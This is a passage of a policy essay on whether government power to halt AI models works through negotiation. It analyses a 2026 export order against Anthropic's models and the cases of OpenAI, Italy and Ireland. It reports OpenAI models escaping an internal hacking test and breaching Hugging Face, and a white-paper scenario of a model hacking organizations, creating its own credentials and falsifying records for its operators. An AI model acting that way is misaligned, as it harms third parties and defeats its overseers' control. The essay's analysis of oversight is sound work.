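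Openness also doesn't fix a weak remedy. The Britax settlement took effect even though it was public and a published dissent explained its faults. In July 2015 the CPSC and IKEA announced that two children had died under the company's MALM dressers, and offered owners free kits for anchoring the dressers to the wall. Gregg blames section 6(b) for the years of vague warnings before that, but this announcement named both the company and the dresser. A 22-month-old boy died under a MALM dresser in February 2016, and IKEA did not recall the dressers until that June.

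## The 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the agreements that followed

On June 12, 2026, the US government issued its first order limiting the release of a leading AI model. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both off for everyone that evening. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily a few hours earlier. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a similar request about its own new model.

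OpenAI agreed after Anthropic had refused and received an order, which looks like a shadow effect. But OpenAI had other reasons to agree, and officials were asking it for much less than they had asked of Anthropic.

### The executive order of June 2

On June 2, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave federal agencies 60 days to build a voluntary process for checking new AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models." Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to pick those partners.

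The order states that nothing in its vetting section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, repeats this and adds that the administration is not in the business of "picking winners and losers." The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the process "voluntary in form" but noted it created classified benchmarks and a government-managed review before release.

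The disclaimer applied only to the section on vetting, and a later clause preserved whatever powers other laws already gave to agencies. The Commerce Department therefore kept the power over exports that it had before June 2. The executive order neither authorized nor ruled out the license requirement that the department imposed on Anthropic ten days later.

### From the launch to the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, including automated filters that block risky requests.

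Some officials were uneasy before Fable's launch. Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a dozen American companies in April, then to about 40 more in consultation with security agencies. The government later approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes Washington Post reporting that this damaged trust and that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before the launch.

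On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy first mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else. A source in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

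Senior officials met the next morning. According to a person close to Anthropic, they first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes. Over three calls, officials urged the company to pull Fable voluntarily. Amodei replied that the bypass was narrow and that the officials had misunderstood the risk. Herrera and Nolan report that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

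Officials described a frantic 24-hour effort to persuade the company. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted one official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours." The 24 hours probably run from Jassy's warning on Thursday, but Anthropic had a little over five hours between the first attempt to reach Amodei and the order. By comparison, the FDA's model letter gives a food company two working days.

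### How an export rule became a halt order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Anthropic had to apply for a license "until further notice" and faced criminal and civil penalties for not complying, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export," so the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and all its foreign customers, including those living in America.

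Although the letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, the company could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it could comply only by cutting off all users. The export rule therefore worked as an emergency order. It took effect immediately, without a prior hearing, and took both models off the market.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

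The regulation required Commerce to find a risk, which is much easier than proving harm or a violation, and it did not require a hearing. Anthropic's formal remedy was to apply for a license from the department that had just imposed the requirement. By contrast, companies subject to FDA food orders and NRC orders can take their objections to a presiding officer.

Lutnick gave only a general reason. He cited possible use of the models by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report summarized by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

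Lawyers questioned almost every step of the legal argument. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule covered only model weights, the numbers a developer sets by training, and the administration had chosen not to enforce it. Export law also defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify such an item.

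Another problem was that Anthropic's customers use its models remotely and never receive a copy. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule also names particular countries, whereas Lutnick's requirement covered every foreign person.

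In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal think tank LawAI, raised a possible free-speech problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. He told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground." In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, also called the controls unprecedented. Mayer Brown did accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

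An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, while Anthropic complied and negotiated. Anthropic's choice was sensible even if the order was likely to fail in court, because an order can harm a company before a court overturns it. The earlier bargaining model did not account for this harm.

Suppose that an order that stands costs the company $200 million, and one that a judge lifts after a few weeks still costs $60 million in lost sales. There is an even chance that officials will issue the order, and a one in five chance that it will survive in court. The chance of an order that stands, *q*, is then only 0.1, which was too low to produce a full pause before. But the expected cost of refusing is now

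0.5 × (0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 60) = $44 million,

so the company would rather accept a pause that costs $40 million. A power on weak legal ground can therefore still produce agreement if it works faster than the courts.

### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

The administration's worry started from Anthropic's own statement that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the general public. Fable gave the public the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept the model's hacking skills out of reach. Officials had the NSA review Amazon's findings and felt that this gave them "proof" of a problem. They also say that Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Waiting could have done lasting harm, because a foreign intelligence service that used the model to find secret flaws in American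 systems would still know about them after the model was withdrawn.

Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, known flaws. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a method that defeated them broadly. The company argued that no developer could yet prevent every bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts."

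The public evidence on the specific bypass favors Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some from rivals, could find the same flaws. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

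Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research center at Georgetown University, also thought it was widely accepted that developers can't fully prevent such bypasses. She said the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Yet the order did not cover OpenAI's models.

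The administration has a better argument about timing. On June 12 officials could not know how serious the bypass was, and a short halt while they checked might have been justified. That argument gets weaker with each day of a halt, and this one lasted 18 days.

The order also drew suspicion because it singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. A more innocent explanation is that officials had a specific report about Fable and none about its competitors.

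### How the controls came off

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, but Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the two sides soon talking daily again.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. He wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," but he did not explain what this meant. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

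Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned on July 1. Reuters saw his letter. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to

- detect and address security risks proactively,
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and
- report malicious activity to the government.

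He added that the department could reimpose controls if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The June 30 letter resembles an NRC confirmatory action letter, but the NRC published the one it sent to Davis-Besse. Anthropic also agreed to do much more than fix the problem that led to the order. The filter dealt with the bypass, but Anthropic also accepted a duty to cooperate that covers models it had not yet built. Noah criticized the FDA for obtaining this kind of concession. The duty may be a good idea, but no published finding explains why the risk from Fable justified it.

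### The request to OpenAI

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, a family of models led by Sol. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners. Bloomberg put the number of partners at 20, according to Quartz (2026).

The government approved access "customer by customer," as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo quoted by The Information. OpenAI's executives could not say how officials decided. The company sent a list of names and received feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

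In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and wrote that it should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 7, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9, after a 13-day limited preview. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent in the weeks before the launch.

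### Why OpenAI agreed

The sequence of events supports a shadow effect. Anthropic refused a request and lost its two best models for more than two weeks. OpenAI, whose new model had comparable hacking skills, then accepted terms it openly disliked. According to The Decoder, Lutnick called Altman with a warning even after OpenAI had told senior officials about its plan for a limited release. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure agencies across the government had examined and approved the model. OpenAI probably took the call seriously, since it had just seen him shut down Anthropic's models.

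But OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Its arrangement also resembles the process in the June 2 executive order, under which developers and officials choose a model's first users together. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this connection itself. The formal process did not exist yet, so the company may have been following an early version of it.

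OpenAI also had its own security concerns. It wrote that Sol fell short of its highest internal threshold for hacking ability, but that tests could not capture every way people might misuse the model. It cited this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Anthropic had released its first Mythos model to selected partners in April, two months before the order. Caution could therefore explain why OpenAI started with a small group, but it does not explain why OpenAI let officials approve the members.

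The commercial explanation is harder to separate from the threat. OpenAI wrote that a limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability." That could mean it expected officials to block or delay a wider launch if it refused a limited preview. It might also have hoped that goodwill would give it more influence over the permanent rules. OpenAI was unlikely to lose many customers to Fable by delaying, since Fable was unavailable until July 1.

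Anthropic's request was also much more costly to comply with than OpenAI's. Anthropic had to withdraw a product that, by its account, was already deployed to hundreds of millions of people, while OpenAI only had to postpone most of a launch. If postponing costs $10 million and an order that stands costs $200 million, a company should agree to postpone whenever *q* is at least 0.05. OpenAI might have put *q* that high on June 11.

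Anthropic's conduct fits this explanation. Several weeks before the order, officials asked it to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and it did so quickly, according to a source close to Anthropic. It seems to have accepted an easy request without an order and refused a more burdensome one.

The order probably made OpenAI more willing, and perhaps quicker, to accept the government's terms. But OpenAI may well have agreed to some kind of limited release anyway. One acceptance after one refusal is too little evidence to measure the order's effect, especially when the requests were so unequal.

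### Did other developers freeze their releases?

The order does not seem to have stopped releases across the whole industry. Anthropic warned that new releases would stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer, but the government did not. OpenAI's 13-day preview is the only documented delay at another developer, and some customers had access to its models throughout. There is no record of Google, Meta or any other developer holding back a model because of the order.

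Some developers may have delayed a release without announcing it, but the visible reaction was alarm. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that export controls encourage alternative suppliers to develop, and some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch."

The order also divided the president's allies. The weekend after it, David Sacks, an adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, wrote that the next move was Anthropic's. By the end of June he was warning that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril," according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Given this division, a developer facing a similar request later might reasonably doubt that the administration would act so drastically again.

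### What the public could see

Reporters uncovered most of the terms. On June 18, six days after the order, the four House members were still asking Lutnick to confirm what kind of letter he had sent and which laws it relied on. They also asked whether he had first requested a voluntary pause, and what it would take to lift the controls.

| Document or request | How it became public | What outsiders still could not see |
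|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | The White House published it | The vetting framework, which was still confidential on September 9 |
| Order to Anthropic, June 12 | Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained copies | The evidence behind it |
| Letter on Mythos 5, June 26 | Reporters saw copies | What Anthropic had promised on protocols, standards and releases |
| Request about GPT-5.6, June | Reporters learned of it, and OpenAI confirmed it | How officials chose which customers to approve |
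| Letter lifting the controls, June 30 | Reuters saw a copy | How officials would judge whether Anthropic had kept its promises |

Lutnick's public explanation for lifting the controls was vague. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic was more forthcoming and published four commitments. It would give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quickly share information about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. It described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Its announcement did not mention that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments to the government, so a reader who saw only the announcement would have taken the package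 for ordinary voluntary cooperation.

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab criticized the arrangement as a "backdoor licensing regime," and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, complained that it had no consistent rules or public transparency. If officials turn down a developer under such a system, the developer has no published standard to cite and no way to appeal.

On September 9, a coalition of 28 groups asked the president to publish the vetting framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation released the letter (ARI, 2026), and its signatories included the progressive Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity. The coalition accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but warned that sharing a framework only with the largest developers could enable regulatory capture.

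This kind of capture is closer to Stigler's examples than to Davis-Besse, because the losers would be smaller competitors who don't know what the tests require. The warning is plausible but unproven. In June, at least, informal vetting caused delays and lost sales for two of the largest developers.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the announcement to praise the administration's preference for working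 with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By December 31, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Missing a deadline carries no penalty.

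No official appears to have publicly linked the accord or its deadlines to the threat of another order. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. This is the kind of regulatory threat that Segerson and Miceli modeled, and it could motivate companies that never expected an export-control letter. The vice president's remarks suggest that companies may also cooperate in the hope of avoiding regulation altogether.

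Anthropic signed the accord three months after Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if it stopped cooperating on protocols for future models. If Anthropic withdrew from the audits, he might argue that it had broken its promise to cooperate, although the reported terms of his letter do not mention audits. The other five signatories have made no such promise, as far as the public knows. A company that misses the December 31 deadline will therefore lose little unless officials respond with a power from outside the accord, as they did in June when Anthropic would not withdraw Fable.

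## Whether an AI halt power would act mainly through negotiation

A threat to halt an AI model should influence its developer if the developer expects to keep dealing with officials, would lose a lot from a halt, and believes officials can recognize a real danger and enforce a halt order. The two sides also need time to negotiate. Most of these conditions hold for a hosted model, which customers reach through servers the developer controls. Fewer hold for models that the developer has released for download, uses only internally, or is still training.

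Repeated dealing is the easiest condition to satisfy, because only a handful of companies build leading models and officials keep making requests of them. Anthropic and OpenAI received requests in June and another in September. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the September request was to withhold models from British testers until the White House had taken steps to make sure American systems were secure. A company that gets several requests a year has to consider how refusing one will affect the next.

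The other conditions depend on what officials want to stop.

| Target of the order | What the order could stop | What the company would lose | Could officials spot the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | All access, within hours | Sales and customers | Often, because outsiders can test the model |
| Released weights | New downloads from the developer, but not existing copies | Little, once the model is public | Yes, but they may not know who is running it |
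| Internal use | The company's own use of the model | Research time | Rarely, unless the company tells them |
| Training run | Further training | Time, and perhaps a launch date | They could find the site, but not easily judge the model |

### What refusing costs a large developer

The earlier bargaining model needs bigger numbers for a leading AI company. Suppose that a hosted model earns $60 million a day (all the figures in this example are invented). Officials ask the developer to restrict it for five days, which would cost $300 million. An ordered halt would last 18 days, like the one in June, and cost $1,080 million. If *q* is the chance that refusing leads to such a halt, the company agrees when

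300 ≤ 1,080*q*, or *q* ≥ 0.28, approximately.

Both costs are proportional to the number of days, so the daily earnings cancel out. The company should accept any restriction shorter than 18*q* days. If *q* is 0.1, the limit is 1.8 days, so the company turns down the five-day restriction and offers something smaller. If *q* is 0.5, it would accept up to nine days.

One visible order could move a company from the first position to the second. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that officials are willing to use the power, and that willing officials would halt half of the companies that refuse. Then *q* is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If officials then halt a rival's model, the developer knows they are willing, and *q* rises to 0.5.

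By the same reasoning, if a rival refuses a request and nothing happens, the developer should lower its estimate of the probability that officials are willing to use the power from 20 percent to about 11 percent, and *q* falls to about 0.06. But a year in which nobody refuses gives the developer no reason to change its estimate, because officials had no occasion to use the power. On this simple account, disuse weakens a threat only when companies refuse requests, although a change of administration could also revive the old doubts.

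The real increase after June was probably smaller than a rise from 0.1 to 0.5, because the order's legal basis was contested and other developers could think their own cases were different.

### ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in Ireland

European regulators have already bargained with AI companies over suspensions. The two best-known cases concern data protection, so they are only a partial guide to a dispute about dangerous capabilities.

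In Italy the order came first. On March 30, 2023, the national data protection authority, the Garante, urgently limited OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data, according to Mondaq. It objected that OpenAI lacked an adequate legal basis for using people's data for training and had not clearly told them how it did so. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* adds that the regulator had received a report of a data breach ten days earlier.

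OpenAI began negotiating within a week. Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the regulator's decision on the company's offer, records a meeting on April 5 and letters on April 6 and 7 in which OpenAI offered to cooperate and asked the regulator to revoke the order. The Garante replied with conditions, most of them due by April 30. OpenAI had to keep out children under 13 and older minors who lacked parental consent. By May 15, it also had to run a publicity campaign about its use of personal data, according to Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023).

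ChatGPT returned on April 28. By then OpenAI had published a page explaining to users and non-users what data it used to train its models, according to Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023). The Garante kept its investigation open and reserved the right to take further measures.

OpenAI and the Italian regulator were therefore bargaining over how to end an order, as in Anthropic's case in June 2026. Losing Italy for four weeks must have harmed OpenAI far less than a worldwide halt would have, yet the company offered changes almost at once. It may have worried that other European regulators would follow Italy.

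The Irish case came closer to a pure threat. The social media company X was using its European users' public posts to train its AI model, Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission discussed this with X at length without resolving it. The commission then applied to the High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets the commission ask a judge to suspend data processing when it sees an urgent need.

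On August 8, 2024, X agreed to suspend its processing of personal data while the Data Protection Commission's section 134 application was before the court. *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (Data Protection Commission, 2024) notes that the commission had never used section 134 before. On September 4, X made its undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The commission therefore got what it wanted by starting to use the power, even though it had no record of using it.

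However, the suspension came late. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) reports that the undertaking covered EU users' posts that X was to use for Grok between May 7 and August 1. X gave the undertaking a week after that period ended.

A safety halt would probably be harder to settle than either of these disputes. The Garante could list what OpenAI had to change, and OpenAI knew how to make changes such as writing a privacy notice. If officials halt a model because it evades its operators' controls, nobody may know how to fix it, so the company may have no repair to offer. The privacy disputes could also wait a few weeks, while a safety problem might be more urgent.

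Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had something nearer to a halt power. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that in serious cases the office can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers designed to escalate, beginning with demands for documents, much like the enforcement pyramid. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission's first enforcement step was to send AI companies requests for information. So far the European power is working mainly through negotiation, but it is only a few months old.

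### Dangers that officials can't see

A threat is weaker if the company doubts that officials understand the danger. Before its full powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviews leading models. The administration told the center to pause its public reports on those reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center can still advise officials, but a developer's rivals and customers are less able to check whether a request rests on good evidence.

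Internal use is the hardest to judge from outside. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research points out in a commentary by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, that companies feel strong pressure to disclose an incident that harms someone else but can keep quiet about one that stays within their own systems. The EU's duties for the riskiest models apply once a company puts a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

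The chance of an ordered pause can't be higher than the chance that officials find out about the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pausing an internal model would cost a company $50 million in lost research time, and an ordered pause would cost $200 million. The company will agree to pause only if the chance of an order is at least 25%. If officials have a 20% chance of learning about the danger, the chance of an order is at most 20%, even if they would be certain to issue one once they knew. A stronger halt power would not help much in this case, but a duty to report might. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat.

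Training runs are easier to find than models already in use. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), points out that training a model takes far more computing power than everyday use, so training sites are fewer, larger and more visible. A company can also resume a run after a pause, so it loses mostly time. That makes a pause easier to concede, but officials who want one before the model is finished have to argue from what it might become able to do.

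### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models escaped an internal hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. People propose a halt power for events like this, but federal officials don't appear to have publicly asked OpenAI to stop anything.

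According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main intrusion took place from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed its involvement on July 21. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

Officials mostly asked for information. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (Fox Business, *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*). On July 31 the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter released by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The same day, European Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and had not decided whether to follow up formally (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after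 rogue AI agent hacks*). In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

State officials went further on August 3, when the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI to "immediately cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, until it could show that it could run them safely. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), also told OpenAI to preserve its records and said the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. The attorneys general had no halt power, so they would have needed to persuade a judge to stop the tests. Alabama followed up three weeks later with a subpoena,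 according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026).

OpenAI did much more than most of these officials asked. It deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off its researchers' access to it, according to OpenAI (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped its leading models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted approved work piece by piece. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards good results, on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

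The attorneys general had asked OpenAI to give up hacking tests, but it did not. It described stricter controls on such work and continued smaller evaluations. The attorneys general might have accepted that, since their request allowed tests that OpenAI could show were safe.

An official request is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's first restrictions, which the company imposed well before the states' letter. Fear of future orders is harder to rule out, because the government had shut down Anthropic's models only a month earlier. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger life or the economy, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*.

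OpenAI also had its own reason to slow down. On August 7 it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the incident. Its safety policy required it to slow development in that case. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company told reporters its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

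Anthropic faced the same government but behaved differently. On July 30 it disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies during tests. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies' models may have posed different dangers, but the contrast suggests that fear of the government was not the main reason for OpenAI's pause.

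### When there is no time to negotiate

The July incident also moved too fast for negotiation. If a regulator had learned of the intrusion into Hugging Face when it began, on Saturday, July 11, and had sent OpenAI a letter giving it two working days to answer, as the FDA does with food companies, OpenAI could have waited until Tuesday, July 14, to reply. By then the main intrusion would have been over. In fact, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for eight days, so negotiation could not have started during that time.

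OpenAI's new internal procedure is much quicker than the process in June, when more than five hours passed between officials' first attempt to reach Anthropic's chief executive and the order. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company eventually wants a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

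Government shutdowns may also fail for physical reasons. There is "no single plug to pull," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), because powerful AI systems run across many computers. Colgan and colleagues examine whether the US government could stop an AI system that had escaped control by cutting off its electricity, and conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly.

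They arrange the possible responses as a ladder with six steps:

1. The developer, or the company using the model, monitors it and detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects it from networks and cancels its passwords and other credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data center's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Officials force internet and network companies to cut the facility off.
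6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity.

Private companies carry out the first four steps. If they don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Colgan and colleagues call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop." Officials might not know where the system was running. Even if they did, backup power could keep the data center running, as it did in two recent events when data centers lost their grid connection.

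In one of their scenarios, a mid-sized company licenses a leading model, adapts it for hacking and runs it on rented computers. Over several weeks, the model breaks into a few hundred organizations, creates new credentials for itself and gives the company false records. The developer can't shut the model down because it doesn't control the adapted copy. The company could try, but the records make everything look normal.

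The threat of a halt order would do little to prompt voluntary action here. The mid-sized company may never have dealt with the regulator, and it can't be frightened into fixing a problem it doesn't know about. Even a company that knows about the problem and wants to stop its model may be unable to. Colgan and colleagues add that cutting off the electricity is unlikely to work if the system can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

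The weakness of power cuts matters less in an ordinary dispute with a large developer. Nobody had to cut off Anthropic's electricity in June. So a threat can be credible to a company that controls its model and intends to obey the law, even if the government has no good way to stop the model by force.

A halt power would have to exert any influence on a fast emergency before it began. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible, and argues that the second kind requires immediate investment in resilience. A halt power could encourage such preparation if officials were willing to delay a launch or a training run when a company had not tested its shutdown procedures. The company and the regulator could then negotiate for weeks over monitoring and drills,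 with no emergency under way.

A simple estimate suggests that companies might respond to the threat of a halt. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. If monitoring cost the developer in the invented example $100 million a year, it would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a $1,080 million halt by a little over nine percentage points. The company would also save the cost of any incident that the monitoring prevented. But the threat encourages monitoring only if good monitoring makes an order less likely. If companies think officials will choose their targets for political reasons, they have less reason to spend the money.

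### Open weights and foreign competitors

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can obey a halt order by no longer offering downloads, but it can't recall the copies on other people's computers. It may lose little by agreeing to a recall, because the recall would achieve almost nothing. A regulator therefore has nearly all of its influence over such a model before release. A developer that dislikes the regulator's demands could publish early to end the argument, though this is unlikely for a company that makes its money by selling access.

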